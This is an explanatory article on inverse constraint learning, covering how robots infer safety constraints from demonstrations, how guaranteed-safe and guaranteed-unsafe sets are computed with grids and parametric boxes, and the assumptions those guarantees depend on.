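# Conservative estimates of safety constraints inferred from demonstrations

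## Inferring a constraint from safe behaviour

Inverse constraint learning infers an unknown constraint by watching agents that respected it. The agents may be people steering a robot arm, drivers in traffic or programs. The constraint limits which states they may enter, or how much of some harm they may accumulate on the way to a goal. Most of the research comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards to make sequences of decisions.

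Constraints need to be inferred because people leave their most obvious rules unsaid. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast or cleans the dishes and knows without being told not to break the plates, while a household robot does not. Engineers can write down a limit on joint torque, but rules like not breaking plates are hard to express mathematically and easy to forget. They can instead be learned from behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the constraint as the "do not do that" part of a task, which a designer can then combine with a reward that already specifies the goal.

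A robot that mistakes forbidden behaviour for allowed behaviour may cause the accident that the constraint exists to prevent, whereas the opposite mistake loses time. Some methods therefore return a set of states or behaviours with a proof that the true constraint allows everything in it. The proof always depends on assumptions about the demonstrators and the form of the constraint.

### What a detour reveals

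A commuter drives to work in 14 minutes every morning, although the route over the old bridge would take 10. An observer knows the roads, the car, and that the commuter cares only about arriving early. Such a commuter would take the faster route if they could, so the observer can conclude that something on it is off limits to them, perhaps because of a weight limit or a permit zone.

This inference fails if we don't know what the commuter wanted, because someone who likes the river view might take the longer road even when nothing prohibits the shorter one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why methods in that field usually assume that the learner knows the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety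 Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this assumption by using only the fact that the demonstrators were safe. In the commuter example, we can infer that the streets the commuter used are open to traffic without knowing why the commuter chose them.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) made the argument precise. It treats each task as an optimization problem in which a known cost, such as travel time, is minimized subject to some known constraints (the physics of the vehicle, the limits of its controls, the start and the goal) and one unknown constraint that all tasks share. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that satisfies all these constraints and whose cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best safe trajectory, a condition called bounded suboptimality. Any trajectory that obeys the known constraints and has a cost below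 the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must break the unknown constraint, because its cost is lower than that of the best safe trajectory.

For a perfectly efficient commuter, δ is zero, and every possible route under 14 minutes must contain something forbidden. If the commuter may waste up to 25%, the threshold drops to 11.2 minutes, and the 10-minute bridge route still falls below it. At 50% the threshold is 9.3 minutes, and the detour no longer implies that the bridge route contains anything forbidden. More efficient trajectories are harder to find for a real robot than routes are on a street map, and Chou and colleagues obtain them by random sampling.

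*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares two research traditions based on this idea. Constrained inverse optimal control uses the demonstrator's efficiency directly, often through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under standard regularity conditions. It needs few demonstrations, but typically requires known equations of motion and an assumed shape for the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can handle unknown dynamics and represent the constraint as a neural network, but it usually needs a great deal of trial and error, which may violate the constraint, and offers few guarantees that the learned constraint is accurate.

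### Many constraints fit the same behaviour

Suppose the bridge route consists of a lane, the bridge and a market square, and the commuter's usual route consists of two other roads. If any subset of these five stretches could be forbidden, there are 32 candidate constraints. The commuter uses the two roads every day, which rules out every candidate that forbids either of them and leaves eight. The commuter also avoids the bridge route even though it is shorter, which rules out the candidate that forbids nothing and leaves seven. At least one of the lane, the bridge and the square must therefore be forbidden, but the commuter's behaviour does not show which.

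A delivery van, subject to the same rules, then uses the lane and the square on another errand, so only the bridge remains as an explanation. If the town has ten other streets that nobody drove on and that would have saved nobody any time, each doubles the number of candidates, to 1,024 in all. These range from a law that forbids only the bridge to one that forbids every street on which the observer has seen no one drive. All of them fit the data perfectly, so the problem is ill-posed, meaning it has no unique answer. Kim and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose between constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits.

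Fitting the demonstrations more closely does not help here. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. In its model, the probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all permitted trajectories. Each added prohibition that still permits the demonstrations reduces this sum or leaves it unchanged, so the demonstrations become more probable or stay equally probable. If there is no limit on the candidate constraints, forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do therefore always gives the best fit.

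Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple prohibition at a time and stopping once the fit barely improves. The resulting guess is plausible but can be too permissive. In their simulated grid world, the procedure missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never have made that move even if it were allowed.

### Verdicts on which all candidates agree

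A learner can instead keep every candidate and trust only what they have in common. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, set out the definitions. The safe set contains the states that the true constraint allows, and the unsafe set contains all the others. The consistent constraints are the candidates that the demonstrations do not rule out; machine learning researchers call such a collection a version space. Writing F for this collection, the two sets that matter are

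- guaranteed-safe set = all states x such that every constraint in F allows x
- guaranteed-unsafe set = all states x such that every constraint in F forbids x

Everything else is undecided. If the true constraint was among the original candidates and the demonstrators behaved as assumed, then the true constraint is still in F, so any classification shared by every candidate in F is correct. In the town, the van's trip moves the lane and the square into the guaranteed-safe set and the bridge into the guaranteed-unsafe set, while the ten side streets stay undecided.

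No street was guaranteed safe unless someone had driven on it. If any set of streets might be forbidden, the demonstrations are always consistent with a constraint that forbids every untried street. To guarantee that an untried street is safe, the learner needs a constraint parameterization, which is an assumed family of shapes to which the constraint belongs.

A speed limit is the simplest case. Scobee and Sastry mention a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, on a road where the legal limit is 100. Suppose the learner is given that the rule is a single upper limit, and that a driver who legally holds a steady 90 km/h takes at most 20% longer than the fastest legal trip. The limit is at least 90, because the driver obeyed it. It is at most 108, because with a higher limit the driver's trip would take more than 20% longer than the fastest legal one. All speeds up to 90 are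 guaranteed safe, including 60, which the driver never held. Speeds above 108 are guaranteed unsafe, and those between 90 and 108 are undecided.

The coverage of the demonstrations is how much of the true safe or unsafe set they allow the learner to identify. Chou and colleagues measure it as the overlap of the learned set and the true set divided by their union. For the speeds, coverage of the safe set is 90/100, or 90%. The learner identifies 392 of the 400 km/h above the limit as unsafe, so coverage of the unsafe set is 98%.

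### Two meanings of "conservative"

An estimate is conservative if it lies entirely inside the set it estimates. The definition doesn't specify which set, and the choice makes a large difference for a robot.

Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h. "Speeds above 108 are illegal" is a conservative estimate of the unsafe set, because it labels no legal speed as illegal. It is dangerous to use as an obstacle map, because all its errors are illegal speeds left unmarked. A planner that treats every unmarked speed as free may choose 105 and break the law. "Speeds up to 90 are legal" is a conservative estimate of the safe set. A planner that stays within it cannot break the limit, but it also cannot use the legal speeds between 90 and 100.

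Published papers apply the word "conservative" to estimates of both the unsafe set and the safe set. In the 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues, the "conservative estimate" is a set of states inside the unsafe set. Their 2019 paper computes conservative estimates of both sets, and a planner can use the guaranteed-safe regions to generate new safe trajectories. The "conservative safe set" of Lindner and colleagues lies inside the true safe set. Kim and colleagues use "overly conservative" to criticise constraints that forbid whatever the expert did not do. Their criticism is fair with regard to usefulness, since a robot under such a constraint may be unable to do a new task. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, acknowledge the same weakness in their earlier approach. The guaranteed-safe set can be tiny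 or fall into disconnected pieces, and then no guaranteed-safe plan reaches the goal.

### Limits on every state and budgets for a whole policy

The bridge and the speed limit are hard constraints, which the agent must satisfy at every moment. Zhang and colleagues write such a constraint as c(x, u) ≤ 0, which must hold with probability one for the state x and the control u at each time step.

Much of reinforcement learning works with a budget instead. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charging station must stay below what the battery holds. No single stretch of road is forbidden; what counts is the sum. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward, and one or more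 cost functions with thresholds. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is safe if for each cost c with threshold ξ

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ξ

where s and a are the states and actions at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later costs count for less.

Because this constraint limits only the average, it is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Under an expected-energy budget, some trips may end with a flat battery if others use little energy. Similarly, if a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the threshold is 0.01 without discounting, a policy that crashes on one trip in 200 counts as safe. A threshold of zero prevents this, as Liu and colleagues observe, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. *A Survey of Constraint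 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven such formulations and describes how two of them are related. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so limiting expected visits to 0.01 also keeps the probability of any visit at or below 1%.

With a budget, the safe set is a set of policies, since no state is safe or unsafe by itself. A demonstration is therefore also a policy, and one recorded trip is weak evidence of whether that policy kept to the budget. Lindner and colleagues describe each demonstrated policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of chosen features such as speeding or tailgating. They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features.

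### Constraint and penalty

A designer could also penalise bad behaviour in the reward instead of using constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from demonstrations, would in effect learn such a penalty. The learned reward may reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly on the original task, but it causes problems when the task changes.

Liu and colleagues show this with two paths. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids the state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by giving it any penalty greater than 1. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the shorter path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the 1.5 penalty goes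 through the state because 8.5 is more than 8.

Chou and colleagues also argue that if avoiding a state is treated as a penalty, as just one more preference, an observer cannot tell whether a demonstrator moved to avoid the penalty or to lower the ordinary cost of the trip. The observer therefore cannot apply what it learned to tasks with other costs. They add that an autonomous car must avoid collisions no matter what it would gain by risking one.

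Sometimes no fixed penalty works even on a single task. *Position* (2025), a paper about deep learning, gives an example that amounts to minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a small limit. The best permitted x is where sin x reaches the limit. If a penalty of weight w replaces the limit, the quantity to minimize becomes cos x + w sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the range. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict, and a weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit.

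This is less of a problem in CMDPs, because for a given task there is a weight at which the penalty accounts correctly for the budget, but that weight depends on the task. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a reward that incorporates the constraint may fail under new dynamics or new safety limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs any reward inferred from a safe expert also makes unsafe policies optimal.

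## A grid world: marking cells that must be unsafe

The commuter had only one faster route to work, but a robot can cross a room in infinitely many ways, and a demonstrator who walks around an obstacle passes up many shorter trajectories. In 2018, Chou and colleagues described a procedure that samples these shorter trajectories, divides the space into cells, and works out which cells must be unsafe. Later methods with guarantees build on it.

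### From one demonstration to unsafe states

As with the commuter's detour, if a demonstration is optimal, any trajectory that obeys the known constraints and scores better on the same objective must contain at least one unsafe state.

The argument fails if the learner leaves out a known limit. Reversing into a parking space takes longer than sliding in sideways would, but cars cannot slide sideways, so the manoeuvre is not evidence of a forbidden area. "Optimal" also has to mean the best of all safe trajectories. If the driver overlooked a faster safe route in another part of town, the learner would wrongly conclude that something on that route is unsafe.

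Suppose a point robot goes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The demonstrator stops at (0, 1) between the steps, for a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. Stopping at (x, y) instead would cost 2 + 2x² + 2y², which is less than 4 for every point inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. If no step may be longer than 1.5, the stop must also lie within 1.5 of both the start and the goal. Every point that meets both conditions is unsafe, because the start and the goal are safe and the stop is the only other state. The point (0.9, 0) is inside the circle, but reaching it from the start would take a step of 1.9, so the learner can't tell whether it is safe.

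Zhang and colleagues still used this inference in 2026. They proved a version of it for short stretches of a demonstration and used that version to generate unsafe examples for training a neural network.

### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

Each trajectory can be treated as a single point whose coordinates are the positions of its free stops. With one free stop in the plane, the lower-cost trajectories form a two-dimensional region, and with 20 they form a region in 40 dimensions. Chou and colleagues explore this region by hit-and-run sampling. The algorithm starts at the demonstration, picks a random direction, finds the segment of the line in that direction that lies inside the region, and jumps to a random point on the segment. It then repeats from the new point.

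In the example, a vertical line through the demonstrated stop (0, 1) gives a segment that runs down to (0, −1). Suppose the algorithm lands on (0, −0.2) and next picks the horizontal direction. The limit on the step length restricts the new segment to x = −0.49 through x = 0.49.

The algorithm's method for finding the ends of the segment depends on the problem. If the equations of motion are linear and the cost is quadratic, the lower-cost trajectories form an ellipsoid, and the ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. If the equations are linear and the cost is convex but not quadratic, the algorithm finds the ends with a numerical root search. In the remaining cases, the line may leave the region and enter it again, so the algorithm guesses a point within some range and, if the guess falls outside the region, shrinks the range and guesses again.

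After enough steps, hit-and-run samples spread evenly over the region. Abbasi-Yadkori, Gabillon and colleagues (2016) proved in *Hit-and-Run for Sampling and Planning in Non-Convex Spaces* that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the dimension, even for some non-convex regions, provided that the region is a smooth deformation of a ball and has no sharp corners. Their bound contains the sixth power of the dimension, which is about four billion for 40 dimensions, so it is of little use for deciding how many samples to draw. The guarantee on the learned constraint does not depend on an even spread, because every sampled trajectory is unsafe wherever it lies in the region. Poor sampling only leaves more cells undecided.

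The method enforces the goal only approximately. It adds a large penalty to sampled trajectories that miss the goal, and accepts those that end within a small tolerance of it. A trajectory that stops just short of the goal could therefore have a slightly lower cost than the demonstration without breaking any constraint.

Sampling took most of the computing time in the harder experiments. On a 2017 laptop, 300,000 trajectories for a point robot took 11.5 minutes, while 10,000 for a simple car took about two hours. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), an extended journal version, explains that when the equations of motion leave little freedom, the region of trajectories with lower objective values is thin and hit-and-run can take only tiny steps.

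### Why short pieces are more informative

A lower-cost trajectory with many new states is weak evidence, because any of those states could be the unsafe one. Suppose it passes through seven cells, and the learner already knows that the start and goal are safe. The trajectory rules out only the candidates that mark all five cells in between as safe. If every combination of cells is possible, it rules out one candidate in 32.

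Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and resample a short piece of it. If only one state changes and the new trajectory has a better objective value, the new state must be unsafe, since all the others come from a safe demonstration. This can rule out half of the candidates at once.

When costs add up along a trip, as time and distance do, lowering the cost of one piece always lowers the total. The algorithm can then sample that piece by itself, in far fewer dimensions. This shortcut can fail for other costs, such as the highest speed reached on the trip. Slowing down one piece may leave that maximum unchanged, and then the algorithm can't conclude that the new trip is unsafe.

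Short pieces do not always have alternatives that are better under the demonstrator's objective. If the demonstrator minimizes path length, no piece of a straight line can be made shorter. A car may also have only one way to get from one fixed point to the next in the time available.

### The integer program and the test for certainty

The learner now has safe trajectories from the demonstrator and unsafe ones from sampling. To combine them, it divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data impose two kinds of conditions:

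- for each demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0
- for each cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1

This is an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can search for a solution. Each solution is a consistent constraint. The cells can also divide quantities other than physical space, such as slope. In one experiment, a simulated robot slipped on slopes of 0.05 or more, and the learner divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into cells 0.005 wide. The learner recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

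A cell is guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe in every solution. Listing all solutions can take as long as trying every combination of cells, so Chou and colleagues test one cell at a time. They add the condition that the cell is safe and use the software to search for a solution. If none exists, the cell must be unsafe. A grid of G cells takes at most G runs, which can be done in parallel. Cells that a demonstration visited need no test.

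An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with three rows and five columns, and each move costs 1. A wall fills the middle row except for a gap at the left end. The agent starts in the fourth column of the bottom row and has to reach the cell two rows above. It goes three cells left, two up through the gap and three right, which takes eight moves.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
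|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | visited | visited | visited | goal | undecided |
| Middle row | visited | must be unsafe | must be unsafe | must be unsafe | undecided |
| Bottom row | visited | visited | visited | start | undecided |

The learner does not know where the wall is. Going straight up in column 4 would take two moves, and the only cell on that path that the agent never visited is the one in the middle row. If the learner forces this cell to be safe, the shorter trajectory contains no unsafe cell and the integer program has no solution, so the cell must be unsafe. The same reasoning shows that the middle cells of columns 2 and 3 are unsafe. In column 5, a trajectory of four moves passes through three unvisited cells. At least one of them is unsafe, but this trajectory does not show which, because if any one is forced to be safe, either of the other two could still be unsafe.

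The demonstration alone reduces the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates to 64, and the lower-cost trajectories reduce these to 7. If a second demonstrator goes from the bottom of column 5 to the top through the gap, the learner learns that both cells are safe, and the true wall is the only remaining candidate.

In such a grid, a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some lower-cost trajectory than a demonstration passes through it and otherwise visits only cells known to be safe. Safe demonstrations therefore establish that the cells they visit are safe, which can also reveal that a neighbouring cell is unsafe. For the same reason, the method can identify unsafe cells only in an outer shell of the unsafe set, as Chou and colleagues prove.

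### A U-shaped obstacle

Chou and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe set to measure how much it helps to consider trajectories shorter than the demonstrated ones. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and minimizes path length. The grid is small enough to list every shorter trajectory instead of sampling. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) candidate unsafe sets.

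| Candidates left after | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Safe and inferred unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

In the upper row, each newly visited cell halves the number of candidates. Since 262,144 is 2¹⁸, the first demonstration visited seven cells. The others added six, two and two, for a total of 17 visited cells, leaving eight unvisited. Given only safe trajectories, any combination of those eight cells could be unsafe, so 2⁸ = 256 candidates remain.

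The shorter trajectories reduce the 256 candidates to three. All three mark the same six of the eight cells as unsafe, and they differ only in whether one of the remaining two cells is unsafe, the other is, or both are. To tell these cases apart, the learner would need a shorter trajectory that passes through just one of the two cells and otherwise stays on safe cells. No choice of start and goal on this grid provides one. More demonstrations would therefore not help as long as the demonstrators minimize path length, although they might if the demonstrators minimized something else.

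The lower row also shows that the learner had found out all it could about the U after two demonstrations. The 48 candidates at that point are the three final possibilities multiplied by the 16 ways to label four other unvisited cells. The last two demonstrations only showed that those four cells were safe.

Both undecided cells are in fact part of the U, so a planner that treated only the six guaranteed-unsafe cells as obstacles could drive into it. Staying in the 17 visited cells would prevent this without excluding any safe cells, because those 17 cells are the entire safe set on this grid.

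### Larger grids and informed guesses

The guaranteed-unsafe set covers much less of the obstacle in larger problems. In one experiment, a point robot moves around a U-shaped obstacle in continuous space, with cells 0.1 units wide and steps of up to 0.5. After eleven demonstrations, the method still could not determine whether the cells beside the long straight edges of the U were unsafe, because no path with a better objective value than a demonstration has just one state there.

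Chou and colleagues fill such gaps with a prior assumption. Among the consistent constraints, they pick the one in which neighbouring cells differ least, because real obstacles tend to be connected. In the point-robot experiment, this recovered the U without error. They also use a version that gives each cell a probability of being unsafe. This version can use trajectories that are only probably unsafe, such as those inferred from imperfect human drivers. Neither version has a guarantee. The assumption that neighbouring cells are similar suits a compact obstacle, but it could leave out a narrow post that no demonstration had revealed.

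### How cells and time steps cause errors

The inference about lower-cost trajectories is exact, but the integer program approximates each trajectory as a list of cells, which can cause two kinds of error.

A cell may contain both safe and unsafe states. If a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration enters the unsafe part, the program may mark the whole cell as unsafe. This cannot happen if the grid is aligned with the unsafe set, meaning that each cell lies entirely inside or outside it.

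The other error comes from recording a continuous movement at separate moments. A car that travels one metre between recorded points can cross a half-metre cell without leaving a point in it. If the skipped cell is the unsafe one, all the recorded points lie in safe cells, but the program still requires at least one of those cells to be unsafe. If demonstrations have visited all of them except one, the program wrongly marks the remaining one as unsafe. To prevent this, the recording must include at least one point in every cell that the trajectory crosses.

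If both conditions hold, the guaranteed-unsafe set lies inside the true unsafe set. For systems that really move in separate steps, such as a piece on a board, the 2018 paper gives another sufficient condition. The unsafe set must be at least as thick as the longest possible step, so that moving straight inward by that distance from any point on its boundary ends inside the set. Chou and colleagues replaced this condition with grid alignment in the journal version. Thickness does not matter for these systems because only the states at each step have to be safe. The demonstrator may jump over a thin wall, so any trajectory that improves on the demonstration must land in the unsafe set at some step.

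When the conditions fail, the method guarantees only that every point in a marked cell is within a certain distance of the unsafe set. If only the alignment fails, this distance is the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a cell, or 0.35 for square cells 0.5 wide. If the recording also skips cells, the distance increases by the width of a sampled piece, meaning the largest distance between any two points on it. Some point on the piece is unsafe, so every other point on it is within that width of the unsafe set. Shorter pieces therefore also make the guarantee tighter.

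The padding can be so large that the guarantee is nearly meaningless. In the simple car experiment, it was 8.2 units on a map about eight units across. The method wrongly marked some safe cells beyond the upper left corner of the obstacle, because the more efficient trajectories through them made up for the detour by cutting through the obstacle itself. These errors were much smaller than the padding allows for, and further demonstrations removed them. When a demonstrator drives through a wrongly marked cell, the method discards the sampled trajectory responsible for the mark.

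The authors add that recording a point in every cell is easy if the cells are large enough. But larger cells are harder to align with an obstacle of unknown shape, and they add more padding when they are misaligned.

### Only visited cells are guaranteed safe

All these results concern the unsafe set. Only the visited cells are guaranteed safe, just as a street in the commuter's town was guaranteed safe only once someone had driven on it. Lower-cost trajectories add no cells to the guaranteed-safe set, because marking another cell as unsafe never conflicts with the requirement that each of these trajectories contain an unsafe cell.

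A planner can therefore guarantee safety only by keeping the robot in visited cells. It can still do some new tasks, for example by following one demonstration to a cell where it crosses another and then following the second, if the robot can turn there. It cannot take a shortcut across open floor that nobody has crossed, even if many people have walked around the edges.

Grid alignment matters even more for the safe set. If a demonstrator crosses only the corner of a cell, the program marks the entire cell as safe, so the supposedly guaranteed-safe set can include an obstacle in the opposite corner. The padding results do not cover this error, which is more dangerous than marking a safe cell as unsafe.

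Grids also become unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. With ten cells along each axis, a grid over a floor plan has 100 cells, while a grid over the position and orientation of a robot's hand, which take six numbers to describe, has a million. The demonstrators would have to visit almost every safe one, because each cell is independent of its neighbours.

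## A robot arm and a quadrotor: sets on which all consistent constraints agree

Many safety rules have a simple shape. For example, a robot carrying a full cup must keep its hand within some range of positions and tilts. A lower and an upper bound on each of the hand's six coordinates describe this rule completely, so the learner can look for 12 numbers instead of classifying a million cells. Chou and colleagues took this approach in 2019. It lets the learner prove that unvisited states are safe.

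### An interval with unknown ends

Suppose a robot moves along a rail, and the safe positions form one interval from a to b, both unknown. Demonstrations visit positions from 2 to 6. A lower-cost trajectory whose only new position is 7 shows that 7 is unsafe. The interval must contain 2 and 6 but not 7, so a is at most 2, and b is at least 6 but less than 7.

Every position from 2 to 6 is guaranteed safe. This would be true even if the demonstrators had stopped only at 2 and 6, because an interval that contains both also contains everything between them. Every position from 7 upward is guaranteed unsafe. Positions between 6 and 7 are undecided, as are those below 2, where the learner has no evidence of a limit.

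The inference can extend even further when the unknown shape is an obstacle. The point robot of the previous section went from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) with a stop at (0, 1), and no step could be longer than 1.5. All stops within reach that have a lower objective value are unsafe. They extend from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5 and from y = −1 to y = 1. If the unsafe set is a single axis-aligned box, it must contain the whole rectangle that these stops span, including points near the corners, such as (0.45, 0.95), where the objective is not lower.

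The same box cannot extend above y = 1, because (0, 1) is safe. It cannot extend past x = −1 or x = 1, because the start and the goal are safe. One demonstration therefore guarantees that every point above y = 1, left of x = −1 or right of x = 1 is safe. A grid would have guaranteed only that the three visited cells are safe. The extra guarantees come entirely from assuming that there is a single box.

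### Asking the solver for a counterexample

Let θ stand for the numbers that fix the shape, and let S(θ) and A(θ) be the safe and unsafe sets that they describe. A value of θ is consistent if every demonstrated state lies in S(θ) and every lower-cost trajectory has at least one state in A(θ). If F is the set of all consistent values, the definitions of the two guaranteed sets become

- guaranteed-safe set = ⋂ S(θ) over all θ in F
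- guaranteed-unsafe set = ⋂ A(θ) over all θ in F

On the rail, θ is the pair (a, b), and F contains all pairs with a ≤ 2 and 6 ≤ b < 7. The intersection of the intervals [a, b] for these pairs is [2, 6].

F usually contains infinitely many values, so the learner cannot intersect the sets one by one. Instead, it uses the same test as on the grid, but now checks for both kinds of guarantee. A state is guaranteed safe if no consistent θ makes it unsafe, and guaranteed unsafe if no consistent θ makes it safe. If the solver finds a θ of each kind, the answer is "unsure".

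| Position on the rail | A consistent interval that excludes it | A consistent interval that includes it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 2 to 6 | guaranteed safe |
| 6.5 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6.8 | unsure |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | none | guaranteed unsafe |

A planner needs whole regions of safe states, and a continuous space has too many states to test individually. Chou and colleagues have the solver find the nearest state to a chosen centre that some consistent θ marks as unsafe. All states closer than that are guaranteed safe. They measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the safe region is a box. On the rail, the nearest possibly unsafe positions to 5 lie just above 6, which gives a safe region from 4 to 6. Around 4 the distance is 2, which gives a region from 2 to 6. The learner repeats this from many centres and joins the regions into a map of safe space.

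If the safe set is a box, the guaranteed-safe set is simply the smallest box that contains all the visited states. Every consistent box must contain this smallest box, and the smallest box is itself consistent, because a trajectory that leaves the true safe box also leaves any smaller box inside it. Lower-cost trajectories therefore add nothing to the guaranteed-safe set in this case and only help to locate the unsafe set.

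### Why a unanimous verdict is correct

The proof that both sets are conservative takes only a few lines. Let θ* be the true value.

1. The demonstrations are safe, so all their states lie in S(θ*).
2. Every lower-cost trajectory breaks the true constraint, so it has a state in A(θ*).
3. θ* therefore meets both conditions for consistency and belongs to F.
4. A state in the guaranteed-safe set lies in S(θ) for every θ in F, and so it lies in S(θ*), the true safe set.

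Replacing S with A in the last step proves that the guaranteed-unsafe set lies inside the true unsafe set.

The proof tacitly assumes that θ* is among the candidates, meaning that the true constraint has the assumed shape and its parameters lie within the range the solver searches. Step 1 requires that the demonstrators never broke the constraint. Step 2 also requires that the learner knows the cost function, the physics and the control limits, and that each demonstration is within the stated factor of the best safe trajectory. If the safe set is a box, lower-cost trajectories do not affect the guaranteed-safe set, so it depends only on the assumed shape and step 1.

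The solver must also be reliable. The integer program expresses "at least one of these inequalities holds" by giving each inequality a 0-or-1 variable and adding a large number M to switch off those that need not hold. If M is too small, an inequality that should be off may still exclude some consistent values, possibly including θ*. Chou and colleagues derive how large M must be. If the search runs out of time, nothing has been proved, so the answer should be "unsure".

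The proof applies to systems that move in discrete steps. For continuous movement, the 2019 paper states that the guaranteed-unsafe set may extend beyond the true unsafe set, but that the guaranteed-safe set remains correct. This holds if the safe set is a box, but it can fail for an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle covers positions from 3 to 3.4. A trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration crosses it, but the recording contains only the points 2.8 and 3.8. Demonstrations have shown that 2.8 and 3.6 are safe, so the learner wrongly infers that 3.8 is unsafe. A single box containing both 3.2 and 3.8 would also contain 3.6, so the learner marks 3.2 as safe, although it is inside the obstacle.

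### Too many boxes or too few

Few real obstacles are single boxes, but a union of enough boxes can approximate almost any shape. The learner has to decide how many boxes to allow. Let N* be the smallest number that describes the true unsafe set exactly. Chou and colleagues prove that allowing more than N* boxes preserves the guarantee, because the spare boxes can be empty and so the true constraint is still among the candidates. But the extra boxes also enlarge F, and an intersection over more candidates can only shrink or stay the same.

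If the learner uses fewer than N* boxes, the true constraint is not among the candidates, and the proof fails. The paper's counterexample is an obstacle that takes two boxes to describe. The demonstrations show that one point at its lower left and another at its upper right are unsafe. A learner with a single box must mark the whole rectangle between these points as unsafe, including some areas that are safe.

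That error only makes the robot take detours, but too few boxes can also make the learner classify an obstacle as safe. The learner inferred from the point robot's single demonstration that everything to the right of x = 1 was guaranteed safe. This guarantee is false if there is a second obstacle at x = 3 that no demonstrator has had to avoid.

Demonstrations alone cannot rule this out, because the data contain no evidence of an obstacle that never affected anyone's path. They can provide only a lower bound on N*, which the learner finds by starting with one box and adding another whenever the integer program has no solution. This bound approaches N* as the demonstrations cover more of the space, but the learner cannot determine when it has reached N*. An upper bound has to come from another source, such as a floor plan. The guarantee holds even if the upper bound is very loose.

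However, a loose bound on the number of boxes can remove nearly all the benefit the learner gained from the shapes. Suppose the bound allows one more box than the data require, and boxes can be arbitrarily small. The learner can then place the extra box on any unvisited state and still fit all the data. As on the grid, no unvisited state is then guaranteed safe. Setting a minimum box size helps where visited states are so close together that an extra box does not fit between them.

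Chou and colleagues tested adding boxes only as the data required them, on a U-shaped obstacle made of three boxes. After the second demonstration, two boxes were enough to fit the data, and the learner marked some safe ground as unsafe. The third demonstration required a third box. The errors disappeared, but coverage fell because more candidates were consistent. In the journal version, the learner was given the number of boxes from the start. It found a constraint that matched the U exactly from six of the eleven demonstrations used in the grid experiment, and the guaranteed-unsafe set covered more of the obstacle than it had on the grid.

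They also tried a diagonal bar. Fitting one, two, three and four demonstrations took at least three, five, six and six upright boxes, respectively. Both guaranteed sets covered far more than they did on a grid, but the theorem does not apply to them because no finite number of upright boxes can describe the bar exactly.

### The arm and the quadrotor

The main test used a simulated arm with seven joints. Its hand had to stay in a box about 1.0 by 1.4 by 1.0 units and could tilt at most 1.5 degrees about two of its axes, but could turn freely about the third. An optimizer produced seven demonstrations that minimized joint movement. For each piece of a demonstration, Chou and colleagues sampled 250,000 lower-cost trajectories and passed 500 of them to the integer program.

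Sampling took 12.5 minutes in total, and solving took about two seconds. Accuracy, the share of a guaranteed set that is correctly labeled safe or unsafe, was 100% for both sets. After seven demonstrations, the guaranteed-safe set matched the true safe set. The guaranteed-unsafe set covered nearly all of the true unsafe set, with a small gap in one of the tilt angles.

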